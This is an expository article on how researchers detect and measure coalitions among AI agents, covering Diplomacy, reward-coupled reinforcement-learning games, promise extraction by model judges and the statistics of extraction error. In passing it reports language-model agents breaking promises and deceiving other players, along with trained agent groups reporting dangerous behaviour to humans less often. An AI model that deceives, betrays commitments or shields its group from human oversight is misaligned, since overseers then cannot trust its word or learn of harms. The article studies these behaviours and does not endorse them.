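# Stated and enacted alliances: how to measure coalitions among language-model agents

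## What counts as a coalition among AI agents

A coalition among AI agents is a group of two or more that favour each other over the remaining agents in a shared game, market or task. Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, play ten rounds of a game in which each holds some food and may pass part of it to another. In the first round, A and B announce a pact to look after each other. C and D never send a message. A and B keep their food to themselves for all ten rounds, while C and D feed each other every round. Someone with only the message log would name A and B as the coalition, while someone with only the record of transfers would name C and D.

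People who call two agents a coalition can mean three things. The agents may have tied interests, so that each does better if the other does well or if both act together. They may have declared an alliance through messages, promises, or a label such as "ally" that each reports for the other. Or they may act as allies by helping each other, sparing each other, or coordinating against someone else. Any of these can occur without the other two. Some of the clearest examples come from Diplomacy, a board game that many researchers use to study negotiation among AI agents.

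### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each control one of the Great Powers of pre-First World War Europe. The board has 34 provinces called supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. A power that reaches 18 centres wins alone, but the surviving powers can also agree to share a draw. Chance only decides which country each player gets.

*The Rules of Diplomacy* (Renegade Game Studios, 2023), the current official rules, gives players 30 minutes to talk before the first turn and 15 before each later one. They usually go off in twos and threes, and they may say anything, true or false. Each player then secretly writes an order for each of their units, and all players reveal their orders at the same moment, so everyone commits to a move before finding out who kept their word. Agreements, even written ones, are not binding, and the only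 penalty for breaking one is whatever the other players decide to do about it later.

All units have equal strength, so a lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender. It needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the attack. If a French army in Marseilles attacks Burgundy with support from a French army in Gascony, it has a strength of two and forces out the single German army there. Defenders can receive support in the same way. A player can also support another player's unit without asking, and the owner cannot refuse.

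Support orders help measure alliances because each one specifies the unit it helps, but some are stronger evidence of coordination than others. Support for a moving unit must match its exact move. If an army in Bohemia supports an army from Munich into Silesia, and the Munich army goes to Tyrolia instead, the support fails. A successful support for another player's attack therefore suggests that the two players planned it together, or that one of them guessed well. Support for a stationary unit only has to specify the unit's province, so a player can give it without communicating with the unit's owner.

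Allies also help each other by staying away. In *Introduction to Diplomacy*, the game's designer, Calhamer (1975), wrote that some of the best alliances are those in which two powers agree to keep out of certain spaces along their common border. Germany and Russia might leave Silesia, Prussia, Livonia and the Baltic Sea empty, for instance. Calhamer thought such pacts lasted because none of these spaces is a supply centre, so a surprise move into one captures nothing at first and gives the victim time to respond. These pacts are hard to count from the record of orders because they appear only as an absence of moves into the agreed spaces.

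### Interests, declarations and deeds, each without the others

The clearest example of tied interests on their own is a three-player game called Matching. *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) used it to test trained agents. Each player picks one of two actions. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player gets nothing and the others get 1/2 each. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3.

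If one player is fixed so that it always picks the first action, the other two do best jointly by both picking the second, which gives them 1/2 each and the fixed player nothing. But if only one of them switches to the second action, its payoff falls from 1/3 to 0. If its partner has switched, it gets 1/2 whether it follows or not. Switching therefore never gives an agent more than staying, and sometimes gives it less. Hughes and colleagues found that agents learning by small steps towards higher reward settled on the fixed player's action, with 1/3 each, unless they started out in the alliance.

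It would be odd to call that pair a coalition, although both would gain from forming one. Such situations are fairly common. Hughes and colleagues drew 1,000 symmetric three-player games at random and found that in 54% of them a suitably stubborn third player could leave the other two in a dilemma of this general sort. Experimenters can also tie agents' interests together deliberately, by making one agent's reward depend on another's success (reward coupling). This gives the agents a reason to ally but doesn't determine whether they do.

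Players can declare an alliance without acting on it, as in one of Renegade Game Studios' worked examples. The Russian player tells Germany that he will move his army out of Prussia. Germany orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin behind it. The Russian army holds, so neither German unit can move. The two players also had no common interest in Prussia, since both wanted to occupy it and only one unit can stand there. Calhamer describes players who agree with everyone before the first move, even where the agreements conflict, and decide which ones to keep as they write their orders. A count of pacts at the end of the talks would rank such a player as the best-connected on the board.

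The support rule also lets agents act as allies without declaring an alliance or sharing an interest. Suppose an Italian army in Venice and an Austrian army next door in Trieste support each other turn after turn, although the players have exchanged no messages and there is no enemy near either province. Their orders would look like those of ideal allies, but each side is giving up a move to provide help that the other does not need. Human players would rarely do this. A language model with a general habit of obliging others might well do it, and so might an agent repeating a routine from earlier games.

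### Stated or unstated, enacted or not

An observer usually has to infer agents' interests from the rules of the game, but can compare records of what the agents say and do. This comparison gives four combinations, since an alliance can be both stated and enacted, only stated, only enacted, or neither.

| | Enacted | Not enacted |
|---|---|---|
| **Stated** | Two players agree to attack a third, and their support orders match the plan | Russia promises to leave Prussia and holds |
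| **Unstated** | C and D feed each other every round in silence | The two learners in Matching, who would gain from an alliance and never form one |

Counting announcements groups kept pacts with broken ones, and language-model agents do break promises. It also misses C and D, which feed each other without announcing a pact. Counting actions catches C and D, but it cannot show whether they have an understanding or just run on the same prompt and would feed any agent.

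One solution is to require both a stated agreement and actions that honour it. Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions*, define a coalition in Diplomacy as a set of honoured agreements. Each agreement involves one unit from each of two players and specifies an action for each unit. A player can hold several agreements at once, with several partners, and these can change every turn. This suits Diplomacy, where an alliance may cover one border and not another, or last two years of game time and then collapse. The definition assumes, however, that players discuss every agreement in their messages. If C and D fed each other for a hundred rounds without discussing it, they would not count as a coalition.

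### Trained agents and language-model agents

Whether a researcher has declarations to study depends on the kind of agent. A reinforcement-learning agent has a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. At first the policy is close to random. The agent plays and receives a number as its reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. This cycle often repeats millions of times. In self-play, the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent, so they improve as it does, and it needs no human games to learn from. Hughes and colleagues used a similar method in which several separate agents learn at once, each from its own reward.

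In both arrangements, agents usually take in numbers and output an action. If two such agents become allies, they don't state it in words. Designers can build a channel for commitments, and Hughes and colleagues later added one that let agents make contracts about their future actions. But these agents can declare only what their designers have given them a way to express.

A language-model agent is a text-generating model inside a program that describes the situation to it in words. The program treats part of the model's reply as a move and sends another part to the other agents as a message. In some experiments, the agent also writes a private plan that the other agents cannot see. All of this is in writing, so a researcher can search the transcript for pacts, promises and threats.

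Some studies rely almost entirely on what agents declare. In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) had six agents, built on models from 2024, sort themselves into teams for answering questions. Each agent belonged to exactly one team. The program asked it whether it preferred to stay or to join another, accepted the answer as true, and moved agents accordingly, one per round. Under the best prompt, 73.2% of episodes ended in a stable division, meaning that no agent, when asked, named a team it would rather be in. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that they assume agents report their preferences truthfully. Agents also have little opportunity to betray a team, because after joining they only contribute an answer to its vote. The figure indicates how consistently these models state a preference and should not be read as a measure of loyalty.

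Language-model agents can also be trained with reinforcement learning. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines such agents, and one of its hypotheses is that their messages increasingly frame alliances around shared adversaries as training continues. These agents have both a reward and a transcript, so a researcher can compare what an agent wrote with what it did and what it stood to gain.

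Economists call unenforced messages "cheap talk" because sending one does not directly affect anyone's payoff. Farrell and Rabin point out in *Cheap Talk* (1996) that such messages can still carry information, because listeners act on what they hear and a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's has a reason to tell the truth. If the speaker would gain too much by lying, the messages become meaningless.

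### Why the choice of measure matters

Studies of AI agents use the word "coalition" for quite different observations. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of language-model agents in a simulated ecology, tags an event as "Coalition Formed" when two or more agents explicitly declare an alliance or agreement. It has separate tags for coordinated attacks and rescues and for sustained reciprocity. Under this scheme, A and B formed a coalition in the first round, while C and D would get the reciprocity tag but never the coalition tag.

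*Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) defines a coalition as a subset of agents whose hidden states, the numbers inside their neural networks, are more tightly coupled to one another than to the rest of the system. This definition does not depend on what the agents say or do. In one test, agents trained separately to imitate the same group behaviour agreed almost perfectly in their actions, but the method found no coalition among them when their inputs were independent. Someone comparing only their actions could easily have reported one. The paper also applies the method to language models, but does not treat the result as proof that a single model contains coalitions in the sense that applies to interacting reinforcement-learning agents.

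These differences cause trouble when results from small trained games are applied to language-model agents. The finding from Matching that simple learners fail to ally concerns actions, whereas *GPS-Bench* (2026), a policy benchmark in which agents stand in for companies and governments, counts proposals. Its agents made 74 proposals for joint action, of which 14 were mutual, forming 7 coalitions, including one between the agents for Anthropic and OpenAI over the Californian AI bill SB 1047. These coalitions don't show that language models can form alliances where reinforcement learners fail, because each is a pair of agents that proposed to each other. Making a proposal risks much less than switching actions in Matching, where an agent whose partner does not follow loses everything. A fair comparison would put language-model agents into Matching with the same stubborn third player and record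 which action they choose, once with no messages and once with a chance to talk beforehand.

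## How reinforcement-learning studies decide who is in a coalition

Most reinforcement-learning agents exchange no words, so researchers must identify allies in other ways. They can either write the coalition into the rewards before training, or give each agent its own reward, let them all learn, and infer any alliances from how the games turn out.

### Writing the coalition into the rewards

The simplest way to tie two agents together is to add a share of one agent's reward to the other's. If A earns $r_A$ in the game and its partner B earns $r_B$, the training algorithm gives A

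$$\tilde r_A = r_A + w\,r_B$$

where $w$ sets the strength of the tie. With $w = 0$, A learns purely for itself. With $w = 1$, a point for B is worth as much to A as a point of its own, so A has reason to give up a unit of food whenever B gains more from it than A loses. B can have a different weight, or none, so the tie may run only one way.

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, uses the general version for any number of agents:

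$$\tilde r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, r_j$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight of agent j's reward in agent i's reward. If every agent has weight only on its own reward, no agents share rewards. If A and B have weight on each other's rewards, C and D have weight on each other's, and all other weights between agents are zero, the experimenter has created two separate coalitions of interest.

The experimenter can therefore check a program that looks for coalitions against the rewards she wrote. Suppose she trains those four agents and gives the program the record of their moves. If it reports a coalition between A and C, she knows it is wrong. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* tests its detector this way, on twelve agents with group rewards.

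However, the key only records who has a reason to ally. If training was too short, or the game gives A no way of helping B, the two will play like unallied agents even though their rewards are tied. A detector that finds no alliance between them would be right about their behaviour, but the key would count this as a miss. It therefore helps to check first that the tied agents help each other more than agents trained with $w = 0$ do.

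Some studies measure ties between rewards more loosely. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) train agents to cook together in a simulated kitchen. Each agent receives a shared task reward plus its own weighted bonus, which is calculated by code that a language model writes. They measure "incentive alignment" as the correlation between the agents' bonuses over time. However, bonuses can be correlated without being coupled. If two cooks each earn a bonus for chopping and both chop early in the episode, their bonuses rise and fall together, although neither earns a bonus from the other's chopping.

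### Inferring the coalition from what agents do

Baker also ran experiments in which agents had to find partners. In a game called Prisoner's Buddy, each of five agents picks another agent or sits the round out. Two agents that pick each other get 2 points each. An agent whose pick is not returned loses 2, and the agent it picked gains 1. Sitting out earns no points. A pair can do well by picking each other every round, but a third agent can lure one of them away and leave the other with a loss. Agents trained only on their own points formed no teams and ended with an average reward of 0.

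Baker trained agents with shared rewards, randomly redrawing the weights that set how much they shared for every episode and showing each agent only a noisy version of them. An agent that is unsure which others it shares rewards with does better if it responds to how they treat it. At test time, Baker turned the sharing off, so each agent played only for its own points. The agents still found partners and often kept them for most of the episode.

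Coalitions are easy to identify in Prisoner's Buddy because the game consists of choosing partners. This is harder in Oasis, a simulated physical world with enough food for only two of its three agents, where Baker looked at who died. When agents had trained on their own rewards, deaths were spread fairly evenly among all three. After training with uncertain sharing, a single agent accounted for up to 90% of an episode's deaths. Baker takes this as a sign that two agents had ganged up on the third, though he calls the results preliminary. One agent might also die most often without a coalition, if it got hurt early and kept returning to food that the other two were each defending for themselves. Counting who attacked whom would help distinguish these explanations.

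### What makes an alliance a dilemma

Hughes and colleagues offer an explanation for why self-interested learners so often fail to pair up. They start from the standard definition of a social dilemma between two players, each of whom can cooperate or defect. Let R be what each gets if both cooperate, and P what each gets if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The game is a social dilemma if:

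- R > P, so both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection;
- R > S, so a cooperator does better with a cooperative partner than with a defector;
- T > R, which tempts players to defect out of greed, or P > S, which pushes them to defect out of fear.

The dilemma is strict if 2R > T + S also holds, meaning the pair earns more in total when both cooperate than when one exploits the other.

An alliance dilemma is a social dilemma that appears between two players in a larger game once the other players' strategies are fixed. Even if the payoffs of all the players in the larger game always add up to the same total, the two can gain together at the expense of the rest.

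Hughes and colleagues found this kind of social dilemma in 54% of 1,000 random three-player games. Each player chooses action 0 or 1. If all three choose the same action, each gets 1/3. A player who alone chooses 1 gets p, and a player who alone chooses 0 gets q. In both cases, the other two split what remains of a total of 1. The researchers drew p and q at random between 0 and 1. For each game, they varied the third player's probability of choosing 0 from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and checked whether the other two faced a social dilemma.

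A game counted towards the 54% if at least one of the eleven versions produced a dilemma. About 12% of these games contained a strict one. Dilemmas were more common when the third player's choice was close to certain. Such dilemmas are therefore easy to find in small games of this kind, but the 54% doesn't measure how often agents would run into one, because that depends on how the third player behaves.

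### Odd One Out

In Matching, fear keeps the two potential allies apart. Odd One Out is a similar game in which the obstacle is greed. A player whose action differs from the other two wins the whole prize of 1, and if all three choose the same action they get 1/3 each. Both p and q are therefore 1. (The main text of Hughes and colleagues' paper prints q = 0, but their appendix has the value that fits the rules.)

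Suppose the third player always chooses action 0. The remaining two can each match it or differ from it, with these payoffs for the agent in the row:

| | Partner matches | Partner differs |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent matches** | 1/3 | 0 |
| **Agent differs** | 1 | 0 |

If both agents differ from the opponent, the opponent becomes the odd one out and takes everything. Both agents would earn more if they matched the opponent. But an agent whose partner matches gets three times as much by differing, and an agent whose partner differs gets nothing either way, so each learns to differ. Hughes and colleagues found that learning tended towards both agents always differing and earning nothing.

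Allies could do considerably better. Suppose each matches with probability m, independently of the other. Both match with probability m², which brings the pair 2/3 between them, and exactly one matches with probability 2m(1 − m), which brings them 1. Their expected joint payoff is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}m^2 + 2m(1-m)$$

The allies' combined average payoff is highest at m = 3/4, where it equals 3/4, or 3/8 for each ally. Hughes and colleagues give this as the best symmetric alliance. If the allies can coordinate, they can do better by taking turns, with A differing in odd rounds and B in even ones. One of them then wins every round, so each averages 1/2 and the opponent gets nothing.

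Similarity between two agents' actions is therefore an unreliable measure of alliance. The learners that failed to ally make the same choice every round, while allies that take turns never do. Allies that randomize independently have zero mutual information between their actions, even though each passes up a better payoff three rounds in four for the sake of the pair.

### Gifting

Hughes and colleagues then tested learners in Gifting, a longer game where help is easier to see. Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. On its turn, a player must give one chip of its own colour to another player or discard it. After fifteen turns, the player with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and tied winners split it.

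If all three players discard their chips, they finish with no chips and get 1/3 each. Two players who swap chips can beat the third and get 1/2 each. But a gift helps only the recipient, so a player who has just received a chip has no immediate reason to give one back, and a player who foresees this has no reason to give first.

Three independent learners at first both gave and discarded. They soon stopped giving, and the games ended in three-way draws. Hughes and colleagues then replaced the second learner with a program that copied whatever the first one did. Because the program returned every gift, the first learner learned to give, and the two shared the prize. The third learner at first learned to discard, then began to act more or less at random because its actions no longer affected its reward.

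The chip record from this second experiment looks like an enacted alliance, with two players giving to each other and excluding a third. But only one of the two learned to do this. The other is a copying program that has no reward and would imitate the first player just as closely if that player threw every chip away. A reinforcement learner formed an alliance when it had a partner that reciprocated, but three learners starting from scratch did not develop reciprocity.

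### Contracts that bind and contracts that punish

Hughes and colleagues added a channel for contracts to help learners make their own alliances. At each step, every player can either offer no contract or name a partner, an action for that partner, and an action it promises to take in return. If A proposes to B that they give each other a chip, and B proposes the same to A, the contract takes effect. Agents see the offers from the previous step and learn what to offer from their rewards in the game.

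In one version the contract is binding, because the environment blocks every move except the promised one. When Hughes and colleagues trained two agents that could sign contracts alongside one that could not, the two signers consistently shared the prize. When all three could sign, they competed for partners. Rewards became erratic, discards fell, and the agents signed more contracts. Over 50 test games, players who signed more contracts for gifts tended to finish with more chips.

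The environment guarantees that every stated alliance under this system is also enacted. The promise-keeping rate is therefore 100% and doesn't measure whether the agents are reliable. The contracts still show whom each agent learned to choose as a partner.

In the other version, agents can break their contracts. After signing, an agent has six steps to take the promised action or it receives a reward of −1. Learning was harder in this version because agents act at random early in training and break most of the contracts they sign, so they learn to avoid signing before they learn that they could keep a contract. To counter this, Hughes and colleagues picked a contract at random for two unattached agents and made each offer it with a probability of at least 0.5. They removed this intervention in the test games.

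The agents first learned to discard, and signed contracts promising not to give each other anything. Later they learned to sign contracts promising gifts to each other, and pairs began to share the prize at the third player's expense. The agents still gave less than agents with binding contracts did. Hughes and colleagues think this was probably because agents did not always keep their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained.

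The early contracts mean very little, because an agent that promised to discard would have discarded anyway. The later contracts are more informative, although the penalty is large for this game. An agent that betrayed its ally, won the whole prize and incurred the penalty would end up with 1 − 1 = 0, compared with 1/2 for sharing the win. Agents that keep contracts under these terms have learned to avoid a penalty, and might drop their allies if it were smaller. Hughes and colleagues report how many contracts agents signed but not how many they broke, so their results do not give a promise-keeping rate.

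### Do these results carry over to language models?

In all of these experiments, training on the game's payoffs shapes the agents' behavior. An agent gives away chips in Gifting because training on that game's rewards made giving more likely. For a language-model agent, the payoffs are usually described in a few lines of the prompt. Its weights don't change during the game, and its habits come from earlier training on other material. It might work out that differing has the highest payoff in Odd One Out and match anyway, because it tends to be agreeable or because the prompt resembles a story about teamwork. The language-model half of *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* has no payoffs, only prompts that describe who is on which team.

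*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) also raises the possibility that weak arithmetic stops language models from properly understanding their payoffs. That seems a minor concern for current models and tables as small as the one above. It's less clear that models will act on the payoffs they understand. One way to test this is to change the payoffs between runs. If A's prompt gives it half of B's points in one run and half of C's in a fresh run, a payoff-driven agent should shift its help from B to C.

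In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting scores highest in any single round but both players do better if both cooperate. The prompt called the moves A and B to disguise the game. Before training, all the models they tested scored higher than they would have by always defecting. As the researchers trained each agent on its own reward, play drifted towards constant defection. The rules stayed the same, so an observer could not have predicted how the models would play from the prompt's payoffs alone.

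The same thing happened in two bargaining games. In one, Trust-and-Split, two agents divide ten coins, which are worth 10 points each to one agent and 1 point each to the other. Private hands of rock, paper or scissors determine who values the coins more. The agents exchange messages before making their claims, and both earn most over many rounds if they reveal their hands honestly and let whoever values the coins more take them all. Agents trained on their own rewards told each other the truth about their hands, but then each claimed all the coins.

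Piche and colleagues also trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which is reward coupling with $w = 1$. Two of these agents averaged 49.9 points each per round in Trust-and-Split, against 27.5 for two agents trained on their own rewards. When the researchers paired one of each, the agent trained on summed rewards got 17.5 and its greedy partner 50.6. Coupling made the agent generous even to a partner that gave nothing back. This generosity is not loyalty to an ally, and a two-player game has no outsider for the players to favour each other over.

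A third training method, Advantage Alignment, accounts for how an agent's actions affect the other player's rewards and how well the agent itself has been doing. Although two of its eight training runs ended in greedy play, it mostly produced agents that cooperated with cooperators and punished greed. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent for its own reward against a fixed agent of this kind, the new agent learned to cooperate. The result is similar to the one with the copying program in Gifting, but here both players were language models.

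Other recent work trains language models as members of a single team. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) give each agent part of a table of ratings and ask the team to find the best option. They reward an agent for a message according to how much it helps its teammates. If a message raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/4 to 1/2 for each of two teammates, given what they know, it is worth two bits, one for each teammate. They penalize invented ratings. All three models trained this way had a higher total score on seven unfamiliar tasks than when trained on the team's final result alone. The agents' messages show how well they share information, but not whom they would choose as an ally, because they have no rival team and nobody to betray.

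Shared rewards also make it hard to tell which agent contributed what. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) addresses this by training each agent on an estimate of its own contribution to the joint result. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents on one collective reward, without estimating individual contributions. Each group consists of a chief executive and the specialists it hires. All the agents run on the same model, which they trained across 147 environments and which learned to divide up work and review it.

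Coupled rewards do not appear to have taught the model a general habit of cooperating. When Zarov and colleagues tested it in separate collective-action games, cooperation did not improve uniformly and varied with the incentives and with how the game enforced its rules. In other tests, agents had a chance to report dangerous behaviour to humans. They almost always refused to take part in the harm, but in two of three scenarios they reported it less often as training went on. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded reporting to anyone outside the group. The decline could also look like a group protecting itself from outsiders, and their experiments do not isolate the cause. They also did not train a single agent on the same tasks with the same amount of computing power, so it remains unclear whether the collective reward contributed to the decline.

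## Finding declared alliances in what agents say

Language-model agents usually state their alliances in words. For example, agent A might write to agent B, "We're allies now. I'll give you two units of food next round if you give me one." To measure alliances from messages like this, a researcher has to decide what to count, find every instance, check the results against human readers' judgments, and record whom each commitment binds and for how long.

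### Choosing what to count

The simplest unit to count is the message, which either contains a commitment or doesn't. Counting messages that contain commitments shows how much agents talk about cooperating. But a pair that repeats one pact in five messages will look five times as allied as a pair that states its pact once.

A specific promise is more useful because anyone can check it against the record of transfers. For example, A might promise to give B two units in the next round if B gives one. Kulkarni and colleagues look for similarly specific agreements in Diplomacy. For each turn and each pair of players, they go through the players' units one by one and check whether the pair has reached an agreement about that unit.

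A researcher can also ask A to label its relationship with B or to choose a group to join. The answers are easy to collect, but calling B an ally doesn't commit A to any particular action, so the researcher has no specific promise to compare with A's later moves.

### Keyword lists and model judges

The simplest way to find promises is to search the transcript for phrases such as "I will", "I promise" and "let's". A search is a useful baseline because it gives the same result every time, but it picks up threats as well as promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had off-the-shelf language models play Diplomacy against each other. In one game, the model playing France demanded that Italy pull back two armies, and offered in return to redirect an army of its own and discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps. If Italy refused, France warned, "I will pivot the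 full weight of my armies south". Both halves of the message contain "I will", but only the first offers Italy anything. A search for these phrases would also miss a promise like "consider Burgundy empty".

Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to judge the messages instead. They tested four models as France, in eight games each. For each message, one instance of GPT-4o recorded whether there was a promise, quoted the relevant words, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 1. It also sorted the promises into four types: defence (such as non-aggression pacts), offence (joint attacks), neutrality (staying out of a conflict) and support (backing another player's units). When there were several candidates, the researchers kept the one with the highest confidence, which probably favours blunt promises over vague ones.

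Another instance of GPT-4o then compared each promise with France's next orders and marked it as kept or broken. France could break a promise by attacking a player it had promised to leave alone, by supporting someone else's attack, or by failing to send promised help.

The instructions leave a lot to the judges because they treat any forward-looking statement about cooperation as a possible promise. If France writes that it should work with England in the north, it's hard to say which orders would break that promise. Conditional promises are also hard to judge, because the instance that looks for promises can mark one as conditional, but the instance that checks them can only answer "kept" or "broken". If A offers food in return for food and B sends none, A can withhold its food without breaking its word, and neither answer describes this well.

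### Comparing predictions before and after a conversation

Kulkarni and colleagues rely less on wording and look for conversations that change what a player seems likely to do. GPT-4o first reads the turn's messages between two players and lists every place they mention. A smaller model then predicts the next order for each of their units, once without the conversation and once with it. This model comes from Cicero, a Diplomacy agent that Meta built in 2022, and learned to predict orders from conversations in which human players were truthful. For example, it might give an Italian fleet in the Ionian Sea a 10% chance of sailing to the Eastern Mediterranean without Italy's conversation with Austria, and 70% with it. A jump like that suggests that the two players agreed on the move.

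The method discards a unit if the two players are too far apart to cooperate, or if its predicted move involves no place the players mentioned. For the remaining units, a simple statistical classifier decides whether there was an agreement. It uses the probability of the unit's most likely order before and after the conversation, and how widely the model spreads its predictions over the possible orders.

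This method can detect agreements the players never spell out, but it would probably miss promises that leave the prediction unchanged. If Germany promises to stay out of Silesia, and the model had already predicted that the German army in Munich would hold, the conversation hardly changes the prediction. For this reason, many of the border pacts that Calhamer admired would be hard to detect.

To test the method, Kulkarni and colleagues hand-labelled 16,962 cases from five games between human players. Each case is one unit, for one pair of players, in one turn. Only 444 cases (2.6%) contained an agreement, so a program that always answered "no agreement" would be right 97% of the time. Instead of accuracy, the researchers therefore used precision (the share of detected agreements that are real), recall (the share of real agreements that are detected), and F1 (the harmonic mean of the two).

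They trained the classifier on 80% of the cases and tested it on the other 20%. If the test cases had a proportional share of the agreements, they contained about 89. The last two columns below are estimates based on that figure.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreements found | False detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking GPT-4o directly | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 42 | 119 |
| Changes in prediction alone | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 40 | 53 |
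| Hybrid of the two models | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 43 | 25 |

All three methods find slightly less than half of the agreements. The hybrid's advantage is that it produces far fewer false detections.

These scores come from 2022 and 2024 models reading messages between people. A current model would probably beat 0.34 when asked directly. Language-model agents also write differently from human players, so anyone who uses either method on them should label a new sample by hand.

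### Checking an extractor against human readers

Duffy and colleagues checked their promise judge by comparing three versions of GPT-4o, which differed only in how much randomness they allowed, on the same 50 messages. The versions agreed 84% of the time. This sounds better than it is, because two judges that give the same answer to most messages will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

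$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance would produce. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Duffy and colleagues report a kappa of 0.5, which implies that chance would have produced about 68% agreement. They treat this as validating their method, but three versions of one model are likely to make the same mistakes.

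*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a mistake of this kind. A model judge had flagged agents for stating false facts even when they were only reporting a teammate's error. Three new model judges labelled 10,992 items, separating claims that an agent asserted from claims that it merely mentioned. The original judge's flags matched the new labels fairly well for mentions (kappa between 0.65 and 0.72) but poorly for assertions (0.36 to 0.41). The new judges agreed well with each other, which shows that their labels are reliable but not that they are valid, and the paper's human labels are still pending. A judge that looks for promises could make the same mistake by counting "Italy promised me it would leave Tyrolia" as a promise by the writer.

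*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) is a better example of how to validate a judge, although it concerns lies rather than promises. Two people labelled 60 items without seeing any judge's answers, then settled their disagreements. They labelled half of the items only after the researchers had finalized the judge's instructions, so nobody could adjust the instructions to fit those labels. To qualify, a judge needed a kappa of at least 0.70 on each half, and the human labels could contradict no more than 15% of the lies it reported. GPT-5.1 passed with an overall kappa of 0.815, and the human labels contradicted 9.3% of the lies it reported.

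A judge that does well on one label may do badly on another. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, compared its model judges with human labels on 40 rounds of play. Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled agents as abandoning an agreement in 22.5% of rounds, against 20% in the human labels, with a kappa of 0.63. This is the closest of these checks to detecting a broken promise, but the human labels include only eight such rounds, so a few different answers would change the kappa considerably. The same model labeled agents as recovering from a misunderstanding in 47.5% of rounds, against 15% in the human labels, with a kappa of 0.12.

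Human readers also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match their labels. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), which examines deceptive behaviour in 48 game logs, human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79 with each other and 0.71 with a model judge. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) found that language models agreed moderately with experts about the tactics in Diplomacy messages, while crowd workers agreed with the experts markedly less. A researcher who checked a model judge against crowd workers might therefore reject a good judge.

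### Recording whom a promise binds, and for how long

A promise from A to B isn't evidence of how A will treat C, so each promise has to be recorded with its recipient. The recipient of a private message is easy to identify because the message is addressed. A public promise to leave "my neighbours" alone may commit one player to several others, and it's best to record a separate promise to each.

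It is harder to decide how long a promise lasts. Duffy and colleagues check promises only against the next set of orders. In the game with the French ultimatum, Italy complied in autumn 1906, but France invaded Italian territory in spring 1908. Duffy and colleagues describe this as a betrayal, but a check of the 1906 orders alone would not detect it. If promises were instead left open until the end of the game, nearly every player would look treacherous, because most alliances in Diplomacy end eventually. If a message gives an end date, the researcher can use it. Otherwise, it is probably fairest to report results for several periods, such as one turn, one game year and three game years.

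### How extraction errors change the promise-keeping rate

Suppose that a share $p$ of the promises an extractor detects are real, and that agents keep real promises at a rate $k$. The rest are false detections, and the agent's later action happens to match these at a rate $f$. The measured promise-keeping rate is then

$$m = pk + (1-p)f$$

As an illustration, suppose agents keep 90% of their real promises and their actions match 30% of the false ones. With the hybrid's precision of 0.63, the measured rate is

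$$0.63 \times 0.90 + 0.37 \times 0.30 \approx 0.68$$

These agents would appear to break about a third of their promises, when they actually broke a tenth. With a precision of 0.907, they would appear to break about 16%.

The measured rate is instead too high if actions match wrongly extracted promises more often than agents keep real ones. This could happen if the extractor mislabels vague remarks as promises, because almost any order is consistent with "let's keep things calm in the south". If agents keep only half of their real promises but their actions match 80% of the wrongly extracted ones, the measured rate is 61%.

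The hybrid may be prone to this second error. It appears to take the agreed move from Cicero's prediction of what the unit will do, so even a false detection will often match the player's order. Kulkarni and colleagues' larger sample supports this suspicion. Human players carried out 76% of the 11,008 agreements the hybrid detected. If the hybrid's precision was still 0.63, then even if players kept every real agreement, their orders must have matched at least 35% of the false detections.

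Extraction errors can also make models that behave identically appear to differ. Suppose two models each keep 90% of their promises, but extraction precision is 0.9 for one and 0.6 for the other because the second writes more vaguely. If $f$ is 30% for both, their measured promise-keeping rates would be 84% and 66%. Differences in how models write could therefore explain some of the variation in Duffy and colleagues' broken-promise rates, which range from 35% to 51% across four models.

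Missed promises can also distort the measured rate of promise-keeping. The hybrid detects 48% of agreements. If agents kept 90% of those but only 60% of the ones it missed, the measured rate would be 90% even without any false detections, while the true rate would be about 74%. The only way to notice this is to read a random sample of the messages in which the extractor found nothing.

### Asking agents how they regard each other

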